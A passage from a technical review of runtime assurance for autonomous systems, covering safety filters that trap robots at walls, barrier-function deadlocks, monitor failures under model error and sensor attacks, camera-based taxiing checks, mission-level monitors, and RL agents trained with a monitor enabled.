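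Every policy that meets the requirement gives up one reward to make the trip to the goal, and it loses less by going later. If each step reduces the value of a point by 10 per cent, replacing the first visit with the trip loses 0.9 points, while replacing the eleventh loses about 0.11. Any policy that makes the trip can therefore be improved by delaying it, but a policy that delays it for ever violates the requirement, so no policy is optimal.

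Some policies come arbitrarily close to the best value, including one that chooses the backup at random with a small probability. Miller and colleagues leave open how to design such policies automatically. Their method for safety penalizes the program at the step when a crash happens, so it does not carry over to failures to arrive, which happen at no definite step.

### A filter that holds a robot at a wall

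The missing guarantee matters in practice even when the primary controller is well behaved. For example, suppose a small robot on a flat floor moves at exactly the velocity it is commanded to. Its position is x = (x₁, x₂), in metres, and its goal is the origin. The primary controller always commands u = −x, so the robot heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. Without obstacles, it reaches the goal from any starting point.

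Now put a wall in the way, 20 metres wide and half a metre thick, with its front face at x₂ = 1. The robot is in front of the wall and the goal is behind it. A safety filter uses h = x₂ − 1, the distance to the wall. Since h changes at the rate u₂, the barrier condition with k = 1 per second is:

u₂ ≥ −(x₂ − 1)

The primary controller commands u₂ = −x₂, which always exceeds the permitted approach speed by 1 m/s. The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition and leaves the sideways command unchanged. The robot therefore receives u = (−x₁, 1 − x₂). If it starts at (3, 4), both its sideways offset and its distance from the wall shrink by a factor of e every second. After five seconds it is within 3 centimetres of the point (0, 1), in the middle of the wall.

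The robot stays there because the primary controller keeps commanding 1 m/s towards the goal and the filter keeps cancelling the command. The robot breaks no constraint, and the proof holds at every moment. A route of about 20 metres leads round either end of the wall, but no part of the system searches for it.

Pushing the robot a metre along the wall does not help, because the sideways command −x₁ brings it back. Control engineers call such a rest point *asymptotically stable*, meaning the system returns to it after any small disturbance.

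The outcome is different for a round obstacle. Replace the wall with a pillar of radius 1 metre, centred at (0, 3). The robot can again come to rest, this time at (0, 4), where the command points straight at the pillar's centre. But suppose the robot is slightly to one side, at a small offset x₁. The primary controller still contributes a sideways velocity of −x₁. The filter now pushes outwards at about 4 m/s, perpendicular to the pillar's surface, and because the surface curves, this push has a sideways part of about 4x₁. The sum is:

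rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 4x₁ = 3x₁

The robot's offset from the centre line grows about twentyfold every second, so the robot slides round the pillar and continues to the goal. A robot stays stuck only if it starts exactly on the centre line and nothing disturbs it. This rest point is unstable and real robots always meet disturbances, so it is mostly harmless.

The same calculation works for any smooth obstacle. If the face has radius of curvature R at the rest point, and the rest point is at distance d from the goal, the offset grows at the rate d/R − 1, so the robot is trapped whenever R is larger than d. For example, a face 4 metres from the goal traps the robot even if it bulges gently, with a radius of 5 metres.

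A different primary controller might detect that it was stuck and plan a route round the end of the wall. The safety guarantee holds whichever of these controllers is installed, but progress depends entirely on that choice.

### Adding a progress condition to the filter

An obvious remedy is to make the filter enforce progress as well. Engineers measure progress with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal. Everywhere else, V is positive and some available command can reduce it. For the robot, V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) is a natural choice. The controller then looks for a command that both reduces V and satisfies the barrier condition.

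At the wall, no command can meet both conditions, because reducing V at the point (0, 1) requires u₂ < 0 and the barrier condition requires u₂ ≥ 0. The usual controller therefore always enforces the barrier condition, even when this prevents progress. It allows a shortfall in the required decrease in V but penalises it, and chooses the command that minimises the penalty plus the size of the command.

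Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, worked out where such a controller can come to rest away from the goal. Some of these points lie in open space, where the plant's own motion, such as a current carrying a boat, exactly balances the softened push towards the goal. The others lie on the boundary of an obstacle. For a robot that moves exactly as commanded, these are points where the direction that reduces V fastest points straight into the obstacle.

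Their second theorem gives a condition under which a boundary rest point of such a robot is a trap. Let c be the number for which the gradient of V equals c times the gradient of h at the rest point, and let H_V and H_h be the matrices of second derivatives, which measure curvature. The rest point is asymptotically stable if:

H_V − c H_h > 0

The proof needs this condition to hold only for directions along the boundary. A flat wall has H_h = 0, so the condition holds for the robot's V and the middle of the wall is a trap, which agrees with the filter calculation. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rest point that fails it may still be a trap.

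Reis and colleagues simulated an example in which even a round obstacle traps the robot. The obstacle was a pillar of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), and V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), which weighs sideways error six times as heavily as error in x₂. At the rest point (0, 4.5), c is 3, so the value along the surface is 6 − 3 = 3. A robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the pillar, failed to reach the goal. With equal weights and the same safety constraint, the value would be 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot would slip past.

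*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) also locates the rest points, for the same general class of plants that Reis and colleagues treated, and proposes a modified controller. Reis and colleagues instead rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the direction of progress never points straight at the surface. They prove that this leaves no rest points on the boundary, provided that the obstacle is convex and V is not perfectly round, since rotating a round V would change nothing. In simulation, the trajectories that had been stuck reached the goal. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will reach the goal, because the robot could still stop in open space or keep moving forever without arriving.

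In their later paper, Reis and Aguiar call V and the barriers *compatible* if the goal is the only stable rest point. They derive conditions for compatibility for two classes of plant when V and the barriers are quadratic, and describe a controller that adjusts V until those conditions hold. They assume that the goal lies in the safe set and that the obstacles do not overlap. It is reasonable for the definition to allow unstable rest points, because with an obstacle in the plane, no continuous command law based on position alone can bring a robot to its goal from every starting point.

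A progress condition therefore needs a V that accounts for all the obstacles at once. Geometry is enough to construct V for one convex obstacle, but for a building full of corridors, constructing it amounts to knowing a route to the goal from everywhere. A team that knew this would have solved much of the synthesis problem that Abate and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Some remedies for deadlock put safety at risk. Reis and Aguiar describe a method that resolves some deadlocks by slightly perturbing the filter's constraints, but if the system is stuck on the boundary of the safe set, the perturbation can take it outside. They also point out that a stuck system may be arbitrarily close to an unsafe state, which pushes designers towards larger margins.

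### Deadlines and reserves as safety constraints

Arrival by a deadline is a safety property, so a designer can extend the induction proof to cover it by adding the remaining time to the plant's state. The recoverable set then contains the combinations of position, speed and remaining time from which the backup can still arrive on time.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has 6 kilometres to go and 15 minutes left, and its backup controller can guarantee an average of 10 m/s. The backup needs 10 minutes, so the primary controller can waste 5 minutes before the monitor must intervene. The proof assumes that the route stays open and that the backup can drive all of it at an average of at least 10 m/s. If the backup can only brake, the recoverable set contains no state in which the vehicle still has distance to cover, so the proof does not apply.

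A deadline can also conflict with the other constraints. Standing still keeps a vehicle away from a wall, but it can be dangerous in traffic and does not keep the vehicle on schedule. If people block the road for 6 minutes, the vehicle cannot both avoid hitting them and arrive on time. The designer has to decide in advance which requirement takes priority, and the proof can then cover only that one.

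Energy reserves are easier to guarantee, because the backup can often protect them by ending the mission. Miller and colleagues note that running out of fuel can count as an unsafe state. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues took a similar approach to a surveillance drone's battery in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Their monitor calculates the most charge the drone could use over the next two decision periods. If the charge left after that might not be enough to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, the backup lands the drone.

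The proof guarantees that the drone will land, but not that it will keep patrolling. The drone is meant to revisit every surveillance point indefinitely, which is a liveness property, and Desai and colleagues do not include it among the properties they prove. Control returns to the primary controller once the battery is above 85 per cent, which assumes that someone recharges the drone after it lands. Requiring enough charge to finish the patrol would be a stronger constraint, but a backup that lands at once could not satisfy it.

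### Proofs that control returns

A backup that keeps control permanently ends the mission, even if it was needed only for a second. In the basic algorithm of Abate and colleagues, once the primary controller fails to supply an acceptable plan, the system completes the last acceptable one and then runs the backup forever. They add that a designer could reactivate the primary controller after recovery without losing the safety guarantee.

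Desai and colleagues prove that the monitor will hand control back. Within the set of safe states, they define an inner set, which they call "safer". The backup must keep the drone safe and, from every safe state, bring it into the inner set within a finite time and keep it there for at least one decision period. This gives the monitor a chance to observe the drone there and return control. From anywhere in the inner set, the drone must also remain safe for two decision periods whatever commands it receives, which prevents the system from switching back to the backup immediately.

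The safety theorem does not require the backup to reach the inner set, but the proof that control returns does. A backup that hovered in place forever could therefore satisfy the safety proof without meeting the conditions for the return of control. To prove that control returns, engineers must show that the backup brings the plant into the inner set under every disturbance in the model.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes general rules of this kind proved at NASA with PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The safety rule covers all possible runs of the system, but the rule for regaining the switching condition establishes only that *some* run regains it. If the model allows several outcomes, such a proof shows that control can return, but does not rule out a run in which the backup keeps control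 forever.

In one application of this rule, a drone meets another aircraft head-on. The backup moves the drone sideways while it continues forward, and returns control once the other aircraft is far enough behind. To keep the drone safe, the monitor must check at intervals shorter than √(2D/A), the time a drone with sideways acceleration A takes to move aside by the required separation D. With a separation of 50 metres and an acceleration of 4 m/s², this is 5 seconds. The proof that control returns depends on the two aircraft eventually flying far enough past each other. At least one of them must therefore keep moving, because two hovering drones would never pass each other.

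Even a guaranteed return of control does not guarantee progress. If the robot at the wall has a backup that reverses two metres and then hands over, the primary controller heads straight for the goal again, the monitor intervenes at the wall, and the backup reverses again. Control returns every time, but the robot goes back and forth forever. To rule this out, a designer needs evidence that the primary controller will do something different after an intervention, such as planning a new route. Neither set of proofs provides this evidence, because both treat the primary controller as a black box.

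## Experiments in which the model, the timing or the measurements are wrong

Engineers cannot use the safety proof to predict what happens when one of its premises is false. A small error in the model might make the backup act a moment too late, or it might let the vehicle travel metres out of bounds. Experiments can show which happens, as long as they actually make the premise false.

### Three monitors and a correct model

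Miller and colleagues compared three monitors in simulations where one vehicle had to follow another closely without coming too near. They mention no difference between the simulated vehicles and the model used for the predictions, so their results show how the monitors perform when the model is right.

One monitor simulated some of the paths the vehicle might take under the primary controller, and switched to the backup if any of them led to a violation. Another used reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every such path. The third was the neural network that Miller and colleagues trained to choose between the controllers. The table gives the percentage of time each monitor left the primary controller in control. The figures are averages over three starting positions, except for the fleet, which had only one.

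| Scenario | Simulated paths | Reachability | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following on a straight road | 68 | 15 | 64 |
| Two vehicles turning in a plane | 67 | 26 | 50 |
| The same with an obstacle | 52 | 77 | 52 |
| Two aircraft among buildings and terrain | 66 | 65 | 88 |
| Leader with a fleet of four followers | not tested | 54 | 47 |

The monitor that simulated paths allowed a violation in 2 of its 12 runs, and the reachability monitor in 1 of 13. The learned switch had no violations in 13 runs. In a further test with 100 random variations of each scenario, neither the reachability monitor nor the learned switch allowed a violation. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. These runs are the main evidence that the learned switch is safe, because no proof covers the trained network.

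All three violations occurred in car following. Miller and colleagues attribute such failures to monitors that check only for constraint violations and therefore switch to the backup too late. In car following, however, they based the switching decision on a calculated recoverable set, which should have prevented late switching. The violations occurred only in runs with a changed starting position and speed, so the follower may have started outside the recoverable set. This would also explain why the learned switch stayed safe from the same starting points. The backup brakes in proportion to its error, while the primary controller brakes as hard as it can whenever the car is too close, so a switch that can use either controller might rescue a car that the backup alone could not. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

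### A robot whose wheels slip

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested one RTA system in three settings: a simulation that used the same model as the monitor, a more realistic simulation, and a real robot.

The robot is a small delivery vehicle that follows a path along a pavement, and its only constraint is to stay within 1 metre of the path. The backup is a conventional steering program that aims for a point some way ahead. The slower of its two versions has a larger recoverable set, and the faster one usually returns the robot to the path sooner. The researchers calculated both recoverable sets in advance, using a model in which the robot instantly moves and turns as commanded. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the robot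 and checks whether at least one version of the backup could recover from there.

Jäger and colleagues made the primary controller dangerous by reversing its steering, so that it turned right when it should have turned left. In the first simulation, the robot moved exactly as the model predicted, and the monitor looked one control cycle ahead, as in the induction proof. They ran 4,000 simulations on random paths. The robot never broke its limit, although it came as close as 0.98 metres.

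The second simulation, run in the robotics simulator Gazebo, added wheel slip, a noisy motion sensor and position updates that arrived only once a second. With the same one-cycle monitor, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres from the path. The researchers then made the monitor look further ahead so that the backup would take over earlier. Looking five cycles ahead was not enough, but with ten the robot stayed within its limit.

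Finally, they drove the real robot around circles with radii of about 5, 2 and 1.1 metres. They tested each backup alone and both together. Added up over all these trials, the results were:

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

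The one-cycle monitor, which had been safe in 4,000 simulations, failed in more than half of its interventions on the real robot. Looking five cycles ahead made the violations much smaller but did not reduce their proportion. The three violations that occurred when the monitor looked ten cycles ahead all happened with both backups available, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to direct switches to the faster backup.

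The result in the last row is encouraging, but it comes from one robot, three circles and one kind of fault. Even if the 70 interventions were independent, the true violation rate could still be about 4 per cent. The experiment also can't show how much of the trouble came from the plant model, because the position measurements got worse just as the wheels began to slip.

The longer look-ahead is a margin that the researchers tuned by experiment rather than derived from a limit on wheel slip. It no longer fits the induction proof exactly, because the proof requires the next state to be recoverable, whereas this monitor checks a state up to 0.75 seconds later, which the robot will reach only if the command stays the same. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the advance calculation, which could replace the tuning with a proven bound.

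They also tested a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, as the primary controller. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 12 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The backup intervened briefly about once per run, excluding activations at the start and end of the track. This network needed little correction, so the reversed steering was the harder test of the monitor.

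### False readings in a mobile network

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* considers an adversary who can replace some of the measurements with any values, whereas the robot's sensors were only imprecise. The plant is a mobile-phone network, and its state is the load on each of six cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. A learned controller adjusts the load, and the constraint is that no cell may become overloaded. The monitor reads eight measurements, six from reports by customers' phones, which an adversary might control, and two from counters inside the base stations.

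Suppose that up to q of the measurements may be false, and that nobody knows which. The paper considers a monitor that leaves the primary controller in charge until the state has left a chosen inner region. It proves that, without measurement noise, this monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the following condition holds:

*After the removal of any 2q measurements, the history of the remaining ones still determines the state of the plant.*

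Control theorists call this *2q-sparse observability*. In the simplest case, several gauges measure the same quantity and one of them may be false. With three gauges, the two true ones agree, so the third must be false, but with only two, a disagreement shows that one is false without showing which. The condition holds for q = 1 with three gauges because removing any two leaves one, and it fails with two gauges because removing both leaves none. The "only if" half of the theorem also assumes that the primary controller can drive the plant into the states that the false readings would hide.

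The monitor needs only the quantities that appear in the safety constraint, which may be only part of the state, so the paper also proves a weaker condition for those quantities alone. The six-cell network tolerates one false measurement if the constraint covers every cell, two if it covers a single cell, and three if it covers only the total load. However, a guarantee about the total load does not prevent one cell from becoming overloaded.

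If the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce identical readings, so no computation on those readings can distinguish them. In the paper's simulation of this case, two measurements were false in the network that tolerates only one. A monitor that acted on just one of the possible states never switched to the backup. The load exceeded its limit at step 16 and eventually reached 53 times the permitted deviation. The simulated network is linear, so a number this large shows only that control was lost.

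A more cautious monitor considers every state that could explain the readings, and switches to the backup if any of them lies beyond the trigger threshold. In the same simulation it switched at step 13, and the deviation never exceeded 0.58 of the limit. The paper proves that this monitor preserves safety even when the observability condition fails, provided that the true state is among those it considers. Availability suffers, because the adversary can force the switch, and the network then loses the benefit of its learned controller.

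With three trustworthy counters inside the base stations instead of two, the monitor can determine the state from those counters alone and tolerate false readings in all six measurements from phones.

These results assume that the monitor has an exact model of the network. When the paper fitted a model to 400 samples of simulated data, an error of only 0.14 per cent raised the calculated tolerance from one false measurement to three. An operator who relied on that figure would overestimate the protection. The network's symmetry makes some changes invisible to certain groups of measurements, but in a slightly wrong model those changes appear faintly visible. The paper therefore recommends counting a change as visible only if its effect exceeds a stated minimum. With that rule, the fitted model gave the correct tolerance.

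In another simulation, the system failed even though all the readings were correct. Real demand rose in one cell, and the system stayed safe with up to two additional sessions per period but failed with five. The monitor switched to the backup correctly, but the backup could not shed the load fast enough, so better measurements would not have prevented the failure.

### Late decisions and old measurements

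The cautious monitor for the mobile network needs several successive readings to work out the state, so its first estimate is a few steps old and must be carried forward to the present. In a test without this calculation, the monitor switched at step 18 instead of step 13. The load had already broken its limit two steps before the switch, and it reached 18.5 times the permitted deviation. The measurements and the switching rule were unchanged, so the outdated estimate alone made the monitor unsafe.

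Computing time can cause the same problem. The network monitor checks every combination of measurements that might be false, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of measurements. According to the paper, this is too slow for the control loop the monitor is meant to protect. In the simulations by Miller and colleagues, the reachability monitor took an average of 876 milliseconds per decision for the fleet of four followers, during which an aircraft at 100 m/s flies almost 90 metres. The learned switch took about 6 milliseconds.

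Jäger and colleagues avoided most of this computation by preparing the recoverable sets in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. During the circle tests, the monitor made 81,749 decisions, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average. The slowest took 4.1 milliseconds, which is well within the 50 available but more than 100 times the average. The researchers call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap.

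Their first simulation also tested the effect of sampling. The recoverable sets assumed continuously updated commands, but the simulated robot held each command for 0.05 seconds. It still completed all 4,000 runs safely, so sampling alone probably does not explain the failures on the real robot. Motor delays might, because neither the model nor a measurement of the monitor's computing time includes them.

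### Checking a network that reads camera images

A camera-based network can produce false position estimates without any adversary, so the monitor needs another source of information.

Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace worked on this problem in 2020 for their taxiing network, which estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Monitors could also estimate that distance by adding up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity, by detecting the painted line with conventional image processing, or by adding up accelerations from inertial sensors. Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence, predicted whether the aircraft would stay on the runway, and could then let it continue, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

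Another monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. The team used it to decide when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and published videos of the results. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the work as a demonstration, which is fair because it shows that the arrangement can work but does not provide a violation rate.

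The three position estimates were also not fully independent. The image-processing monitor corrected the GPS position, and either of these two supplied the starting point for the inertial estimate. If glare or an old painted line caused an error in the image processing, that error could spread to the other two estimates.

Later work changed what the monitor checks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) used a flight simulator to find the conditions in which a similar network works well. One network, trained on images from 9 a.m., became much less reliable after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The researchers turned such findings into rules for the monitor. One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Another switches to a different network when dirt covers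 a critical part of the camera lens. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback takes over.

These rules can stop the aircraft from using the network in conditions where it is known to fail. They provide less protection against an unexpected error. For example, one rule forbids the aircraft to keep heading outwards near the edge of the runway, but it takes the position and heading from the network. If the network wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the runway, the rule will not detect the danger. He and Schumann add data from a navigation system such as GPS, but they do not treat those measurements as verified.

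Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check a neural network's output against the known shape of the runway. The network locates points such as the runway corners in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each. Those estimates are reliable only for images similar to the training data, and on other images the network can assign high confidence to a badly wrong answer. The software therefore calculates the aircraft's position from the points, then calculates where the points should appear from that position. If the two sets of points differ too much, it rejects the result. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect faulty signals.

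This check is stronger than the network's own confidence because the known geometry is independent of the network, but it cannot detect every error. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two independent checks remain. If the network shifts all four corners exactly to where they would appear from a different aircraft position, the points fit the runway perfectly and the software accepts the wrong position. A GPS or inertial estimate might reveal such an error.

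### Wider margins and models that change during operation

Engineers can respond to these failures by making the monitor more cautious or by updating its model during operation. Either can restore a guarantee, but that guarantee then depends on a new bound.

For disturbances, the bound is the assumed range, as in Abate and Coogan's filter. For noisy measurements, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* works out how much noise the cautious monitor can tolerate before it interrupts the primary controller unnecessarily. Suppose that the primary controller should be free to run while the safety quantity is at most τ₀, and that the monitor switches when any possible value exceeds τ. The monitor causes no unnecessary switches if and only if:

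γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the largest total noise over the readings the monitor uses. The number γ measures how clearly a change in the safety quantity shows in the measurements after the worst 2q are removed. In the example network, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.2, so the noise must stay below about 0.046. Accepting more noise requires a wider gap between τ₀ and τ. The proof relies on the bound v and the assumed number of false measurements. If either is too low, the true state may not be among those the monitor considers.

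The same paper also describes measurements that an adversary can influence but not fully replace, such as an average over many phones. The designer then needs a limit on how far the adversary can move each measurement. These limits depend on the network, and the paper does not measure them.

A fixed margin must always allow for the worst conditions, so a model that adapts to current conditions is attractive. Jäger and colleagues do this for bends in the path. A robot that can recover on a gentle bend may be unable to do so on a sharp one, so they calculated separate recoverable sets for different ranges of curvature. The monitor uses only the sets for the bends the robot will meet during a recovery, which gives the primary controller more room than a single set for all bends would.

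The new assumption is that the estimated curvature stays correct until the recovery is complete. The software estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Using more points makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but the software can then underestimate a sharp bend and use a recoverable set that is too large. On the real robot, the researchers used more points to avoid false interventions, accepting some risk of missing a sharp bend.

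The car approaching a wall shows why an accurate estimate may not be enough. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and the monitor measures the available braking as 7 m/s² with an error of at most 1. The monitor uses the lower value of 6 and switches about 37 metres from the wall. The car covers 4 metres during the delay and has just over 33 left for braking. If the road ahead is wetter and allows only 5 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s, even though the measurement was correct when the monitor made it. The designer also needs a bound on how much the grip can change before the car stops. Measuring the maximum grip is difficult in practice because the car would have to brake hard, and gentle braking gives only a lower bound.

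### What the experiments leave open

| Assumption | Experiment | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switching rule is safe when the model is correct | Miller and colleagues: simulated cars and aircraft | Violations in 2 of 12 runs with simulated paths, 1 of 13 with reachability, 0 of 13 with the learned switch | Why a monitor using the recoverable set failed |
| The model describes the plant | Jäger and colleagues: real robot with reversed steering | 27 violations in 48 interventions with the shortest look-ahead, 0 in 70 with the longest | Whether the tuned margin is enough for other surfaces and faults |
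| Decisions arrive in time | Jäger and colleagues: 81,749 decisions on the robot | Slowest decision took 4.1 of the 50 ms available | No proven upper limit, and motor delays are not included |
| The state estimate is current | *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*: simulated network | Peak of 18.5 times the limit with an old estimate, 0.58 with a current one | One small linear network |
| Few enough measurements are false | *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*: two false measurements where one is tolerable | One monitor never switched, and the cautious one stayed safe | Needs an exact model and is too slow for real use |
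| The monitor can detect errors in camera-based estimates | Collins Aerospace: badly trained taxiing network | The monitor intervened in the cases shown | No violation rate, and the position estimates share information |

The simulations by Miller and colleagues and the first one by Jäger and colleagues could not have revealed an error in the plant model. The monitor uses that model to predict the next state, and the simulator uses the same model to calculate what happens. The prediction therefore always matches the simulated result, however badly the model describes the real vehicle. If the monitor and the simulator both use a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the simulated car stops before hitting the wall in every run. The real car would hit the wall on a wet road, but more runs of the simulation would not reveal this.

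These simulations are still useful for finding software errors or a faulty switching rule. To test the model, however, the next state has to come from a source other than that model, such as a simulator with different physics or the vehicle itself. The one-cycle monitor failed in Gazebo before anyone tried it on the delivery robot. Looking ten cycles ahead appeared to be enough in Gazebo, but the real robot broke its limit three times with that setting.

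## Experiments on mission completion and on requirements the envelope omits

Researchers have tried to extend RTA to mission success and to hazards that no written constraint describes. Some give the monitor information about the mission so it can block a command that is safe but would make the mission fail. Others use neural networks to produce constraints that engineers find hard to write by hand.

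### A monitor that checks the mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Chieh Tsai and Salim Hariri simulated a car that had to pass required checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. A planner chose the lane and speed, and the researchers inserted faults into its commands that could make the mission fail without the car hitting anything. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted region, and others wasted so much time that it could no longer finish within its budget.

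The monitor predicts the car's movement and its progress on the mission, assuming the planner's command stays the same for the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted step brings the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or leaves it unable to complete the mission. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

The researchers tested six arrangements, each in 108 runs with faults:

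| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance algorithm | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for vehicle safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
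| Vehicle safety and mission, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The improvement in the completion rate to 73 per cent is well outside the margins of error, which are 8 or 9 percentage points. The zero for the Simplex monitor was certain in advance, because that monitor has no data about the mission.

The monitor that checks mission rules only in the present state had the mission data and detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. By the time a rule is visibly broken, the mission often can no longer be completed. Predicting one step ahead helped only a little, raising completion to 52 per cent and triggering the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, completion reached 72 per cent with about 5 fallbacks per run, and longer predictions added almost nothing.

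Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor rejects good commands when there are no faults. The rate varied between 1 and 11 per cent, with no clear relation to prediction length. All the completion rates in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs at each length, too few to show which length is best.

In a smaller test, Tsai and Hariri took the commands from a neural network that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning to drive on a motorway, and they did not train it further. The network on its own completed 28 per cent of 36 missions, compared with 25 per cent with the Simplex monitor and 75 per cent with the mission monitor. The ordinary planner also completed 75 per cent with the mission monitor, so the source of the commands seems to have mattered less than the monitor and the fallback.

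Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs that failed despite the mission monitor. The fallback had activated in all of them. The car broke a vehicle-safety limit in 24 runs and entered a restricted region in the other 6. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. They conclude that these runs failed because the fallback was too weak to rescue the mission, not because the monitor missed the faults. This fits most of the runs, but in 9 of them the monitor detected the fault late or not at all.

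The 24 vehicle-safety failures, about a fifth of all runs, are a serious weakness. The monitor's design may be part of the cause, because it predicts where the planner's command leads but does not check whether the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards. Miller and colleagues showed that such a monitor can switch too late even when its model is perfect.

The experiment establishes that a vehicle-safety monitor can work correctly while the mission fails. It is much weaker evidence of how large the improvement would be on a real road. Tsai and Hariri chose the faults and scored each run by the same checkpoints, regions and budget that their monitor uses, so the simulation cannot reveal errors in the mission description, such as a map that omits a recent road closure. They also adapted the competing monitors themselves. One of these, ORCA, triggered the fallback almost 50 times per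 run and completed fewer missions than a car with no monitor, which may only mean that it was poorly suited to this simulator. The 108 runs come from three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are probably less independent than the margins of error require.

### Agents trained with the monitor switched on

RTA can also affect mission success by changing how the primary controller learns. Reinforcement-learning programs, called agents, improve by trial and error, and some of their errors would destroy real hardware. Engineers can prevent this by leaving RTA on during training. The agent then never experiences the results of its worst commands, and it may learn to rely on the monitor to correct them.

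In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test whether this happens. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to measure what each contributes. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers trained ten agents per configuration, each from a different random seed, and tested every agent 100 times with RTA on and 100 times with it off.

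In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at a speed below 0.2 m/s. RTA enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. A spacecraft can therefore obey the limit and still arrive too fast, which the researchers count as a crash.

The agent gains one point for docking and loses one for crashing, drifting away or running out of time. It also earns a small reward for every metre it gets closer. Some agents also received penalties. Those trained without RTA lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, and those trained with RTA lost 0.001 points for each step in which RTA intervened.

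The table shows the two-dimensional results for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with an RTA system that switches to a backup after simulating the backup's path:

| Training | Docked, RTA on | Docked, RTA off | Steps above the speed limit, RTA off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No RTA, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| RTA, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
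| RTA, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| RTA, agent learns from the corrected command | 2% | 0% | 90 of 133 |

Agents that trained with RTA and no penalty docked in 92 per cent of tests with RTA on, but in only 34 per cent with it off. Hamilton and colleagues call this dependence. They found it in some arrangements but not others, and conclude that training with RTA always carries a risk of it.

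The agents in the top row complicate this explanation, because they never trained with RTA yet show almost the same drop, from 73 to 27 per cent. Like the dependent agents, they received no penalty for speeding, so they had no reason to learn the limit. The agents that did receive that penalty hardly ever broke the limit and did equally well with or without RTA. This supports another of Hamilton and colleagues' conclusions, that a well-designed reward matters more than keeping the agent safe during training.

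Penalising interventions reduced the gap in this arrangement but did not remove it. The penalty may have been too small, since it was at most a hundredth of the penalty for speeding. The researchers leave the effect of its size to future work. In the three-dimensional task, agents with the same penalty docked in 89 per cent of tests with RTA and 92 per cent without it.

Chance also affects the results a great deal. The researchers trained four batches of ten agents on the two-dimensional task without RTA or penalties. They describe the same training for every batch, but the success rates without RTA ranged from 20 to 47 per cent. Modest differences between other arrangements may therefore mean little. The results for a second learning algorithm, SAC, provide almost no evidence about dependence on RTA in docking, because its agents rarely learned to dock.

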